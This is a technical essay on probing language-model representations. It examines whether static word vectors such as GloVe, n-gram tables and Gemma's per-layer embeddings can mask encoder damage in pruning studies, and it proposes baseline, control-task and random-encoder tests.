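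The tables can be very large. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion in the rest of the language model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next adds 51 billion parameters of n-gram embeddings to a 125-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's table covers sequences of two to four tokens, and the model adds their vectors at two of its 40 layers, the second and the fifteenth. A probe on the first layer therefore receives nothing from the table.

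*Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) takes a different approach, called SCONE. According to *NGM* (2026), an auxiliary Transformer produces the vectors for frequent n-grams. A word's vector then reflects the other words in its n-gram, but no words outside it. Cheng and colleagues note that SCONE adds these vectors at the input layer, so every later layer can use them.

### Per-layer embeddings in Gemma

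Google's Gemma 3n and the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, use tables indexed by single tokens. Google DeepMind calls the design per-layer embeddings and says it gives each layer its own small embedding for every token. *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives E4B's dimensions as 262,144 tokens, 42 layers and 256 numbers per vector. That comes to about 2.8 billion numbers, or 35.2 percent of the model's parameters.

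Raschka, in *per layer embeddings*, explains how Gemma 4 uses them. The model looks up the token's vector for a given layer and adds a projection of the ordinary token embedding. Both depend only on the token, so their sum P is static. The layer then runs its usual attention and feed-forward steps, and the resulting hidden state H′ produces a gate G. The output of the layer is

H = H′ + norm(u(G ⊙ P))

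where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and u projects the product back to the length of the hidden state.

Unlike Engram's gate, G has a separate value for each of the 256 numbers in P. Context can therefore strengthen some parts of the static vector and suppress others, which changes its direction. The probe receives this altered vector, and G comes from the part of the model that a researcher would prune.

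Per-layer embeddings also reintroduce the token's identity at every layer. In an ordinary Transformer, the embedding enters only once, and damaged layers can obscure it. In E4B, even the last of the 42 layers adds new information about the token, so the word should be easier to identify with a probe at the top.

Removing the lookup table would not stop fixed word vectors from reaching the probe this way. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) adapted a Gemma 4 model to produce vectors for search and similar tasks. They dropped the table and computed P from the ordinary input embedding alone, which reduced the resources needed and improved performance. Every layer of their model still receives a vector that, for text, depends only on the token.

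Two related designs differ in how context acts on the rows. *STEM* (2026) puts the table inside the feed-forward block, where a token's fixed row replaces one of the block's projections of the hidden state. The hidden state still supplies a gate that multiplies the row element by element. (*Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) attributes this arrangement to Google as well, but Gemma's table is an addition to the regular block.) In *L³* (2026), the token alone determines which embeddings the layer can use, and the hidden state sets the weight of each one, so the mixture of these static vectors can differ between two occurrences of the same word.

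### Whether the confound extends to lookup tables

Nobody seems to have published part-of-speech or entity probes of these models before and after pruning, so it is unclear whether the tables can hide damage to the network, as GloVe may in CoVe. Cheng and colleagues used other methods to study what Engram contributes, and some of their results relate to entities.

Engram's gates opened strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" in sample sentences. At the last token of named entities, the hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at around layer 12 of a matched model without Engram. This suggests that the table supplies information about names that the network would otherwise need several more layers to assemble. Neither analysis tests whether a probe could label the names correctly.

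In a third experiment, they switched off Engram's output in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual-knowledge benchmarks, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They warn that the results may be noisier because the model had never run without its table during training. Even so, the size of the difference indicates that much of the factual knowledge depends on the table. Knowing whether a name belongs to a company or a city is a similar kind of knowledge.

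Entity labelling would therefore be the most promising task for testing the confound in an Engram model. If a researcher pruned the network but left the table intact, the probe might still detect entity information that the network no longer supplied. This effect should be less certain than in CoVe, because the gates depend on the hidden state. Heavy pruning could close the gates when they should be open, and the table's contribution would then disappear along with the network's.

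Developers have already compressed at least one model's network without compressing its embedding table. According to Liu and colleagues, the official 4-bit release of Gemma 4 E4B stores its linear weights at 4 bits each but keeps the per-layer embeddings at 16. Quantization makes weights less precise, whereas pruning removes them, but a researcher who used a probe to compare this release with the original model would face the same problem of interpretation.

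CoVe is the only model here whose static vectors stayed frozen while the rest of the model trained. The other models' static vectors are trained weights, and a researcher has to decide whether to prune them.

| Route | Static component | During the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation in CoVe | GloVe vector of the word | frozen |
| "Cat" features for BERT and GPT | input embedding of each word piece | trained |
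| Layer mixing in ELMo | layer 0, computed from the word's characters | trained |
| Residual stream of a Transformer | input embedding of the token | trained |
| Engram | vectors for sequences of two to four tokens | trained |
| Per-layer embeddings in Gemma | one vector per token and layer | trained |

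## What the word alone predicts, and how far a score can fall

A static vector can make up for a damaged encoder only as far as the word itself predicts the label. For CoVe, the score of a probe that receives only GloVe vectors measures this limit. Nikoulina and colleagues did not report that score, but Tenney and colleagues had measured it two years earlier, on the same tasks and with the same GloVe table. Their scores give an estimate of how far pruning could have lowered CoVe's. The estimate explains well why CoVe's entity score stayed steady, but only partly explains why its part-of-speech score did.

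### How often a word keeps its part of speech

Almost any English noun can be used as a verb, according to the textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011), but most rarely are. "Flour", for example, can be a verb but is much more likely to be a noun. Other words have only one part of speech, such as "Janet" (a proper noun) and "hesitantly" (an adverb).

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give counts for two standard collections of tagged English, the Wall Street Journal and Brown corpora:

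| | Wall Street Journal | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Word types with one tag | 86% | 85% |
| Word types with several tags | 14% | 15% |
| Tokens of words with one tag | 45% | 33% |
| Tokens of words with several tags | 55% | 67% |

Few words are ambiguous, but they make up more than half of running text. "Back", for example, takes six part-of-speech tags, including adjective in "a back seat" and verb in "back the bill". A static vector is the same in every context, so this ambiguity seems to limit how well it can predict a word's tag.

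Ambiguity matters less than one would expect, because an ambiguous word's tags are rarely equally likely. "A" can be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner. A tagger that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag is right about 92 percent of the time on the Wall Street Journal corpus, while people and the best taggers reach about 97 percent. If this simple tagger gets every unambiguous token right, it must also get roughly 85 percent of the ambiguous ones right. Charniak and colleagues had already reached 90 percent with the same method in 1993.

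Words with more than one possible part of speech are common in running text, but relatively few word types are ambiguous, and relatively few tokens depart from their word's usual tag. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) calls part-of-speech ambiguity "relatively rare", which is true only in the last two senses.

A probe on static vectors can at best give each word its most common tag, so its accuracy on text like the Wall Street Journal's can't go much above 92 percent, however powerful it is.

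### Part of speech in static vectors

To get near that limit, a probe has to predict each word's usual tag from its vector. It can do this because GloVe and word2vec derive a word's vector from the words that appear near it. English nouns tend to follow determiners and adjectives, and verbs tend to follow nouns, so the vectors of words with the same part of speech should share some features.

Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, using word2vec and 2.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They trained one table of vectors on plain text and another on text with a part-of-speech tag attached to every token, which gave the noun "run" and the verb "run" separate vectors. In the tagged table, a word got a row for each tag it received at least five times. This table had 2,056,807 rows, only 17 percent more than the plain table's 1,765,035, so most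 words had just one part of speech that occurred that often. Names contribute heavily to this result, since proper nouns fill 72.7 percent of the tagged rows.

They also tested whether each part of speech occupies its own region of the vector space. For each class they found the 100 directions, out of 300, along which its vectors vary most, and measured how far these overlapped with the directions of other classes. Two random halves of the same class overlapped by 0.55 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two different classes by 0.22 to 0.50. Every class overlapped more with itself than with any other, by about 0.35 for proper nouns but by less than 0.09 for verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

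Names should therefore be easy for a probe to pick out, and verbs and adjectives harder to tell apart. This is an inference, because the overlap describes how vectors vary within a class, not how accurately a classifier separates the classes. GloVe vectors should be harder to separate than these because they merge a word's noun and verb uses. Xue and colleagues found that merging harms verbs more than nouns. On their main verb benchmark, separate vectors raised the correlation with human similarity ratings by 0.016 to 0.033, while on the main noun benchmark the change was never more than 0.007 in either direction. Averaging each word's 300-dimensional vectors back into one removed almost all of the gain for verbs.

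### Labelling a name and finding one

Finding names is hard partly because most words in a text belong to no entity. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual method, which tags each word as beginning an entity, inside one, or outside all of them. This takes 2n + 1 tags for n categories, so the 18 categories in OntoNotes would need 37.

Edge probing gives the probe each entity's boundaries, so it only has to choose among 18 labels. Tenney and colleagues found that the version of BERT that preserves capital letters, which its developers recommend for named entity recognition, did no better than the lower-case version at entity labelling. This is consistent with the probe being given the boundaries, since capital letters are a good clue to where a name is and the probe already has that location.

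The remaining difficulty is that one name can refer to different kinds of things. Jurafsky and Martin's example is "Washington", which can be a person, a sports team, a place or a government. GloVe has one vector for all four meanings. Longer names are often easier because the probe receives every word in the span, and the last word of "Stanford University" is nearly enough to identify the category.

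Static vectors hold a good deal of information about categories like these. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, trained classifiers to recognise 34 semantic classes, such as organization, location and food, in words from Wikipedia. The training and test words were different, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising them. BERT's input embeddings did about as well as GloVe and fastText, and all three did better than random vectors.

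Context helped with words such as "Apple", which is a company in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". Most of the improvement came from the nearest words. A classifier that received only the word "Zande" failed to recognise it as a language (it is also the name of a people). With two words of context on each side, including "speak", it got the right answer.

### Tenney and colleagues' lexical baselines

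Tenney and colleagues took their lexical baselines from GloVe for CoVe, layer 0 for ELMo and the input embeddings for BERT. The scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and BERT-base is the smaller BERT with its layers mixed:

| Model | Task | Static vectors alone | Full representation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Part of speech | 85.7 | 94.0 | 8.4 |
| CoVe | Entities | 88.4 | 90.3 | 1.9 |
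| CoVe | Constituents | 56.1 | 81.6 | 25.4 |
| ELMo | Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 |
| ELMo | Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
| ELMo | Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| BERT-base | Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 |
| BERT-base | Entities | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 |
| BERT-base | Constituents | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 |

(Some differences are 0.1 away from what the rounded scores would give.)

CoVe's encoder added only 1.9 points over GloVe alone on entities, its smallest gain on any task in the suite.

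On part-of-speech tagging, the probe scored 85.7 with GloVe vectors, well below the 92 percent of a tagger that looks up each word's usual tag. The corpora and scoring differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the probe probably failed to recover some words' usual tags from their vectors. With ELMo's layer 0, which works from spelling, it scored 90.4. Tenney and colleagues suggest that vectors built from characters or word pieces may handle word forms better, an advantage they saw most clearly on constituents and semantic roles.

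Differences in F1 can understate how much the encoder helps when GloVe alone already scores well. On part of speech, GloVe alone falls 14.3 points short of a perfect score and the full CoVe falls 6.0 short, so the encoder removes 58 percent of the shortfall. On constituents, it also removes 58 percent, reducing the shortfall from 43.9 points to 18.4. By this measure the encoder helps equally on both tasks, even though its F1 gain is smaller on part of speech. On entities, it removes only 16 percent.

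A gain can also be small when the word alone predicts the label poorly. In one of the other tasks, a set of difficult pronoun problems in the style of the Winograd schema, the probe must decide whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase. CoVe scored 54.3 and GloVe alone 52.1. Pruning could hardly lower CoVe's score on this task, because the encoder had added only 2.2 points.

### How much comes from the neighbouring words

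Tenney and colleagues also measured how much context the probe needs. They let a probe on ELMo's static layer combine each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Using one word on each side closed 72 percent of the average gap between the static layer and the full ELMo, and using two closed 79 percent. With two words on each side, the probe matched ELMo on constituents and closed most of the gap on part of speech. The remaining gap was larger on coreference because the relevant words are often far apart.

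For entities, they tried an even simpler input, the set of words in the sentence without their order. This gave 20 to 50 percent of the encoder's benefit, depending on the model.

To improve on static vectors for part of speech, an encoder therefore mostly needs to pass on some information about the adjacent words, such as whether "is" or "can" comes before "blind". A heavily pruned LSTM might still do this, which makes it more plausible that CoVe's encoder kept its part-of-speech information.

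Nearby words are as sufficient for predicting constituents as for predicting entities and parts of speech, yet CoVe's constituent score fell steeply. So the short range of the context can't be what kept the other two scores up. The clearer difference is that GloVe predicts entities and parts of speech well from the words inside the span, but predicts constituents badly.

### Why concatenation sets a floor

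Because the probe can ignore CoVe's encoder, there is a general limit on how much damage pruning can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a family of predictors, because information that nobody can extract is of little use. An encrypted message contains as much information in the classical sense as the original, but a reader without the key can't predict anything from it. The theory also requires that a predictor can always ignore its input, a condition called optional ignorance. Hewitt and colleagues extend the theory to several inputs, so it covers a vector made of a GloVe part g and an encoder part h.

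Let V be the family of probes, for example all linear probes, and let f(g, h)[y] be the probability that probe f assigns to the correct label y. The best expected loss with both inputs is

L(g, h) = inf E[−log f(g, h)[y]]

where E is the average over all the words the probe might meet, and inf is the lowest value that probes in V can reach or approach. For the lexical baseline, a constant vector a takes the place of h:

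L(g) = inf E[−log f(g, a)[y]]

The argument then has four steps:

1. Take any probe f that receives g and the constant a.
2. By optional ignorance, V also contains a probe f′ that gives the same answer as f(g, a) whatever h is. For a linear probe, f′ sets the encoder weights W_h to zero and adds W_h a to the offsets.
3. The expected loss of f′ on g and h is the same as that of f on g alone.
4. Any loss that is achievable with g alone is therefore achievable with both inputs, so L(g, h) ≤ L(g).

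These steps hold regardless of the quality of h. If h_p is the encoder's output after pruning at rate p, then L(g, h_p) ≤ L(g) for every p. Lower loss means better performance, so the full score cannot fall below the lexical baseline. Hewitt and colleagues also prove that the two losses are equal if the extra input is statistically independent of g and the label taken together. The simplest case is an encoder that outputs zeros for every word.

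The lexical baseline sets a floor on the probe's score only if the probe can use the static embedding g separately and pruning leaves g unchanged. ELMo's layer mixing meets the first condition, but a Transformer's residual stream does not. If researchers also prune the embedding table, the baseline itself can fall.

### Why a measured score can fall below the floor

The inequality applies to the best possible loss, but researchers usually report F1 or accuracy, and a lower loss does not guarantee a higher score. Suppose a probe chooses between two labels for each of ten words. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 every time, its average loss is 0.67 and it gets all ten right. If it gives the correct label 0.99 on nine words and 0.40 on the tenth, its average loss is only 0.10, but it gets one wrong. By the same argument as for loss, the best F1 that any probe in the family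 can reach also has a floor. But training minimizes loss, so it may not produce the probe with the best F1.

The probe also has to learn from a limited sample that the encoder's 600 numbers are useless. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from N examples, and the bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Edge probing has about 2.1 million training examples for part of speech and 128,000 for entities, so, other things being equal, the bound is about four times looser for entities.

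*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that useless inputs unavoidably increase the loss of some training methods. A linear rule with d inputs determines the probability of each label, but only a few of the inputs matter. A method is rotation invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs together doesn't change its predictions. Ordinary gradient descent on a linear classifier has this property, so it can't favour solutions that use only a few of the original inputs. With n training examples, its expected loss exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times (d − 1)/n.

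For entities, (d − 1)/n is about 0.002 with GloVe's 300 numbers and 0.007 with all 900. For part of speech, it is 0.0004 even with all 900. These are rough guides, because the theorem assumes two labels and Gaussian inputs, and Adam, the optimiser Tenney and colleagues used, is not rotation invariant. Still, on datasets of this size, having to ignore a ruined encoder should hurt a probe only slightly.

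On a small dataset, the full representation may score lower than its static layer alone, even though it includes that layer and so in theory should do at least as well. On the Winograd-style task, which has only 1,800 training examples, the full ELMo scored 53.5 and its static layer alone scored 54.3. The difference of 0.8 is well within the task's margin of error of about 3 points.

### Headroom and retained share

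Tenney and colleagues use the word "headroom" for the gap between a lexical baseline and the full model. In a pruning experiment,

headroom = unpruned full score − lexical baseline

and this is roughly the most that pruning the encoder can take away. The retained share is the fraction that survives:

retained share = (pruned full score − lexical baseline) / headroom

A share of 1 means that the encoder still contributes everything it did before pruning, and 0 means that the probe would do as well with GloVe alone. Suppose pruning destroys half of what CoVe's encoder adds on every task. With Tenney and colleagues' scores, the result would be:

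| Task | Unpruned score | Score at a retained share of 0.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.0 | 89.8 | 4.2 |
| Entities | 90.3 | 89.4 | about 1 |
| Constituents | 81.6 | 68.9 | 12.7 |

The damage is proportionally equal, but on a graph of raw scores the constituent line would fall steeply while the entity line looked almost flat. A reader could easily conclude that the encoder had lost information about phrases and kept information about names. Equal drops in raw score are just as misleading without a baseline. A 2-point drop would mean that the encoder had lost 8 percent of its contribution on constituents, 24 percent on part of speech, and all of it on entities.

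The retained share becomes unreliable when the headroom is small. The entity test set has about 13,000 names, and each entity score has a margin of error of up to 0.5 points. If the errors in two scores are independent, their difference is uncertain by about 0.7 points, more than a third of CoVe's entity headroom. An estimated share of 0.5 could therefore reflect a true share anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. On constituents, the same error would change the share by less than 0.03.

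### Comparing the headroom with CoVe's pruned scores

Tenney and colleagues tested a CoVe trained on about 7 million sentences, whereas Nikoulina and colleagues pruned one trained on about 210,000 sentence pairs. Both used the same GloVe vectors, so the lexical baselines should be similar, though the two teams may have trained their probes somewhat differently. If the baselines do carry over, the headroom of the pruned model was as follows:

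| Task | GloVe alone (Tenney and colleagues) | Unpruned CoVe (Nikoulina and colleagues) | Implied headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 85.7 | 93.6 | 7.9 |
| Entities | 88.4 | 92.1 | 3.7 |
| Constituents | 56.1 | 80.8 | 24.7 |

The entity figure is suspicious because an encoder with a thirtieth of the training data is unlikely to have captured more information about names. The higher score probably comes from the probe. If so, GloVe alone would also have scored higher than 88.4 in Nikoulina and colleagues' setup, and the true headroom would be below 3.7.

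Either way, the explanation works well for entities. Even a completely ruined encoder would have lowered CoVe's score by between 2 and 4 points, so the score had little room to do anything but stay fairly level. BERT-base has a larger entity headroom of 5.3, which suggests that RoBERTa's score could have fallen further than CoVe's. The steep fall on constituents also fits, since the score there could drop by about 25 points.

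Part of speech is harder to explain. The headroom is 8.4 in Tenney and colleagues' CoVe and 8.3 in BERT-base. If headroom alone decided how far a score falls, equal damage to the two encoders would lower both scores equally, yet CoVe's stayed steadier than RoBERTa's. (BERT-base is only a stand-in here. Nikoulina and colleagues' RoBERTa was much smaller, and they did not report a lexical baseline for it.)

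CoVe's probe receives GloVe vectors directly, which could explain the contrast. With that input, CoVe's part-of-speech score can't fall below the mid-80s. RoBERTa's probe has no such input, and pruning also affected RoBERTa's embedding table, so its score can fall well below what intact static vectors would give.

But with a floor in the mid-80s, CoVe's part-of-speech score could still have dropped by about 8 points, and Nikoulina and colleagues report that it hardly fell. If the score could fall by 7.9 points, a 1-point fall means the encoder kept 87 percent of its contribution, and a 2-point fall means it kept 75 percent. On these numbers, GloVe alone can't have kept the score steady, so the encoder must still have supplied most of the context it supplied before pruning.

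That is quite believable for part of speech. The small CoVe scored almost as high as the one trained on about thirty times more data, so the useful context must be easy to learn, and most of it comes from adjacent words. Movva and Zhao's pruned translation model also kept its part-of-speech accuracy without GloVe vectors appended.

The conclusion depends on the borrowed baseline. If GloVe alone would have scored 90 with Nikoulina and colleagues' probe, the encoder would contribute only 3.6 points, and a fall of 2 points would mean it had lost more than half of that contribution. Training one more probe on GloVe alone, in the same setup, would provide the correct baseline.

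## Tests for whether the static vectors carry the score

The estimate from borrowed lexical baselines does not show how much CoVe's pruned encoder still contributes to its part-of-speech score. Anyone with the pruned models could test the GloVe explanation directly, and most of the tests only require training more probes. No single test is decisive, mainly because GloVe reaches the probe both as the appended vector and through the encoder, which takes it as input.

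### Probing each part separately

The most direct test compares three probes at each pruning level, one on the GloVe vector g, one on the encoder's output h, and one on the joined vector [g; h]. The probe on g needs training only once because pruning does not change g. If the joined probe's score depends on GloVe, the score on h falls as pruning increases while the score on [g; h] stays flat. Both scores stay flat if the encoder has kept the information.

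The three scores also show how far the two parts overlap. Write S(g), S(h) and S(g, h) for the scores, and S₀ for the score from always guessing the most common label. Then

unique to the encoder = S(g, h) − S(g)

unique to GloVe = S(g, h) − S(h)

shared = S(g) + S(h) − S(g, h) − S₀

In an unpruned model the first quantity is the headroom, and conditional probing is a more formal way to measure it. The table works through an invented example, in which S₀ is 20 and two pruned models have the same full score:

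| Invented scores | Unpruned | Pruned model A | Pruned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe alone | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Encoder alone | 86 | 55 | 84 |
| Both | 90 | 89 | 89 |
| Unique to the encoder | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique to GloVe | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Shared | 64 | 34 | 63 |

Both pruned models have the same full score and a retained share of 0.5, so only the encoder-only score distinguishes them. The encoder in model A has lost most of its information about the labels, but the GloVe vectors make up for the loss in the full score. The encoder in model B has lost almost none. The rediscovery hypothesis is about whether the information survives in the network, so model A would count against it and model B would not.

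These quantities are only a rough guide, because F1 scores don't add up the way amounts of information do. Two inputs can also be more useful together than separately. Suppose a damaged encoder passes on only the previous word. For "blind", g identifies the word and h shows whether "is" or "can" came before it, and the probe needs both to choose between adjective and verb. Such cases lower the "shared" figure and can make it negative.

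A high encoder-only score is also ambiguous. The LSTM takes GloVe vectors as input, so h contains a transformed copy of g, which a probe can use to predict a word's usual tag much as it would use g itself. In model B, the encoder may have kept what it learned from translation, or it may only be passing the word vector through. The split therefore gives a clear answer only when the encoder-only score falls.

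### Zeroing a part or retraining without it

Training a new probe on h alone measures availability, meaning how well a probe could do with only the encoder's output. A researcher could instead take the probe already trained on [g; h], replace g with zeros in the test data, and see how far the score drops. This takes less compute, but it measures reliance, meaning how much that particular probe uses GloVe.

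Zeroing g in a trained probe and retraining the probe without g can give different results. Suppose one number in g and one number in h are each +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. A probe that uses only the number in g gets every word right, and so does a probe that uses only the number in h. Zeroing g leaves the first probe unable to tell nouns from verbs but doesn't affect the second, although both were trained on the same vectors. Retraining either probe without g gives a perfect score. When g and h overlap as much as they probably do in CoVe, the result of zeroing depends partly on which of several equally good solutions the training reached.

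Zeroing g also gives the probe inputs unlike any in its training data, which may cause some of the drop. Replacing g with its average over all words keeps the inputs closer to that data.

Both versions are worth running on a pruned model because they answer different questions. If zeroing h barely lowers the score, the probe was relying on GloVe, as Nikoulina and colleagues proposed. The encoder may still have kept the information without the probe needing it, so only retraining the probe on h can show whether it was lost.

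### Scoring the hard tokens

Overall accuracy mostly reflects tokens that a probe can label without context. A researcher can train the probe as usual but report its accuracy separately on harder groups, such as words that take several tags or tokens whose correct tag is not the word's most common one.

The second group is especially useful for CoVe. A probe that gives every word its usual tag scores zero on it, so a good score has to come from context. In the Wall Street Journal corpus, the usual tag is right for about 92 percent of tokens, and this group is the other 8 percent. Suppose an encoder tags half of this group correctly and still gets all the other tokens right, for an overall accuracy of 96 percent. If pruning halves the number it gets right in this group, overall accuracy drops only to 94 percent, but accuracy on the group drops from 50 percent to 25. If CoVe's part-of-speech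 score stayed flat because of GloVe, accuracy on this group should have fallen steeply.

Because tokens are selected for the group by their correct label, a probe can look sensitive to context when it isn't. For example, a probe that tagged every "back" as a verb would get all of its verb uses right. Reporting accuracy on tokens of the same words that have their usual tag would expose this.

Words that never occur in the probe's training data make another hard group, because the probe can't have memorised their tags. Testing on them rules out memorisation as the source of the score, but not GloVe vectors, which let a probe generalise to unseen words, as Zhao and colleagues' classifiers did. *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021) argues more generally for test inputs that are deliberately harder than the training examples.

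Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, applied a filter of this sort to 17 datasets covering ten tasks. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies whose weights were random, using a linear probe and a perceptron on the top layer. They defined three ways for a probe to succeed by memorising:

- "Mem-Exact" covers test items that appear in the training data with only one label.
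- "Mem-Freq" covers test items that the probe could label correctly from the distribution of their labels in training.
- "Mem-Uniform" is a baseline that picks labels at random with equal probability.

Their published rates don't fit these definitions. They report a Mem-Exact rate of 97.11 percent for part of speech on the Penn Treebank, but Jurafsky and Martin count only 45 percent of tokens in its Wall Street Journal text as belonging to words with a single tag. An item with only one label in training should usually also count under Mem-Freq, yet the Mem-Freq rate is lower in all 17 datasets. The two can't be separate categories either, because their rates on OntoNotes part of speech are 98.06 and 65.40 percent, which total more than 100. The Mem-Exact figures would make more sense as the share of test items that appear in training at all. If so, the filter leaves mostly unseen items.

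The accuracies on the filtered data are safer to use. The table gives them for BERT with a linear probe on OntoNotes. The figures for all items are approximate, because they are worked back from the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report:

| Task | BERT, all items | Random, all items | BERT, filtered | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97 | 62 | 81.6 | 17.4 |
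| Entities | 93 | 51 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Constituents | 72 | 46 | 62.2 | 38.2 |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that random encoders rely on memorisation much more than pretrained ones do, and that biased datasets largely explain why the two often score alike. The part-of-speech results support the first conclusion well. The second needs qualifying, because with this probe the random encoder scored far below the pretrained one even before filtering. Filtering widened the gap from about 34 points to 64 on part of speech and from about 42 to 52 on entities, but left it roughly unchanged on constituents. Their explanation fits the perceptron results better. The perceptron can memorise more, and its part-of-speech gap grew from about 17 points to 55.

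This experiment can't separate the effect of static vectors from that of context, because the random copies had random word embeddings too. A random vector for an unseen word contains no information about its tag, so the random encoder was bound to do badly. BERT's lead on the filtered items might come largely from its trained input embeddings. A version for CoVe would have to include GloVe alone as a third system.

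Filtering can also change the proportion of each label. On OntoNotes coreference, where 78 percent of the test answers are "no", the linear probe's accuracy rose after filtering. It fell as expected once Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two answers. Any score on a hard subset therefore needs a guessing baseline computed on the same subset.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang call their random-tag experiment a control task, and it measures memorisation directly. They draw the random tags in proportion to how common the real ones are. The best achievable score is the share of test tokens whose word appeared in the probe's training data, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest. They define

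selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means that a probe does much better on the real task than at memorising random tags. On ELMo's first network layer, the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 and the perceptron only 4.5. The perceptron scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags but more than 20 points higher on random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise.

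Hewitt and Liang also tried to make the perceptron more selective. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6 and cost only 0.1 points on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help consistently. (It randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and units during training.)

Selectivity changes how one reads a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first network layer beats its second on part of speech, which suggests that the first layer represents it better. The table shows the linear probe's results for both, along with an untrained LSTM run over ELMo's trained layer 0:

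| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM over layer 0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its advantage on real tags comes from word identity, which is easier to recover closer to the input, rather than from a better representation of part of speech. They don't claim to have proved this, but the 6.0-point gap on random tags makes it persuasive. The same reasoning applies to a pruned model, where word identity may be easier to recover from one part of the representation than from another.

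For CoVe, a researcher would run the control task at every pruning level, on both the full representation and the encoder's output h alone. Control accuracy on the full representation should fall little, because the GloVe vector g always identifies the word. If control accuracy on h falls sharply while the part-of-speech score on the full representation stays flat, h no longer identifies words well, and the probe is probably using GloVe to identify them.

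Control tasks only detect memorisation, however. GloVe also lets a probe generalise to words it wasn't trained on, while random tags have no pattern to generalise from. A small probe on GloVe alone could therefore score well on real tags and badly on random ones, which would make it highly selective without access to context. High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out the static vectors as the source of the score.

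### Random encoders

Replacing the encoder's weights with random ones shows how well a probe can score without anything the encoder learned. If the pruned model scores no better than a random encoder over the same word vectors, the encoder's learned weights are not raising its score.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs trained on several tasks with one that had no training at all. They probed for part of speech on the Wall Street Journal corpus, and then repeated the experiment with 10 percent and 1 percent of the probe's training sentences. These are the accuracies for the first LSTM layer, with both trained models having had 5 million sentences:

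| | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| LSTM trained on English-to-German translation | 95.9 | 94.8 | 92.9 |
| LSTM trained as a two-way language model | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM beats the simple tagger by almost 4 points and trails the translation model by only about 2. With 1 percent of the data, it falls 7 points below the simple tagger. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single hidden state, such as "I" from the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP". The untrained LSTM did better at this than every trained model. Training evidently makes the network discard some detail about the exact words and keep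 information that is more useful for tagging.

Their untrained model had random word embeddings as well as a random encoder, so it is a poor stand-in for CoVe with a ruined encoder, which would still have trained GloVe vectors. With all the probe data, random embeddings did about as well as trained ones because the probe could memorise a tag for each random vector. Trained embeddings did better only when the probe had little data. GloVe would also help a probe with few examples, so if a pruned CoVe scored well with 1 percent of the data, we could not conclude that its encoder had survived.

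A closer match would keep the trained word vectors and randomize the encoder above them. Tenney and colleagues did this by replacing every weight above ELMo's layer 0 with random orthonormal matrices, which mix their inputs without stretching them. This random encoder did clearly better than layer 0 alone, but learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of the full model's improvement over layer 0. The random encoder was also much worse than the full model at labelling grammatical relations between distant words. The full model's F1 on that task fell by only 7 points from adjacent words to words eight tokens apart.

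Hewitt and Liang ran another such encoder, an untrained LSTM, over layer 0, and its part-of-speech results are more worrying. It scored 96.3 percent, within a point of ELMo's first layer. With a perceptron probe it scored 97.1, slightly above the 97.0 of ELMo's second layer. When the probe had to find each word's grammatical head, the untrained LSTM scored 79.9 percent, well below the 89.7 of ELMo's first layer.

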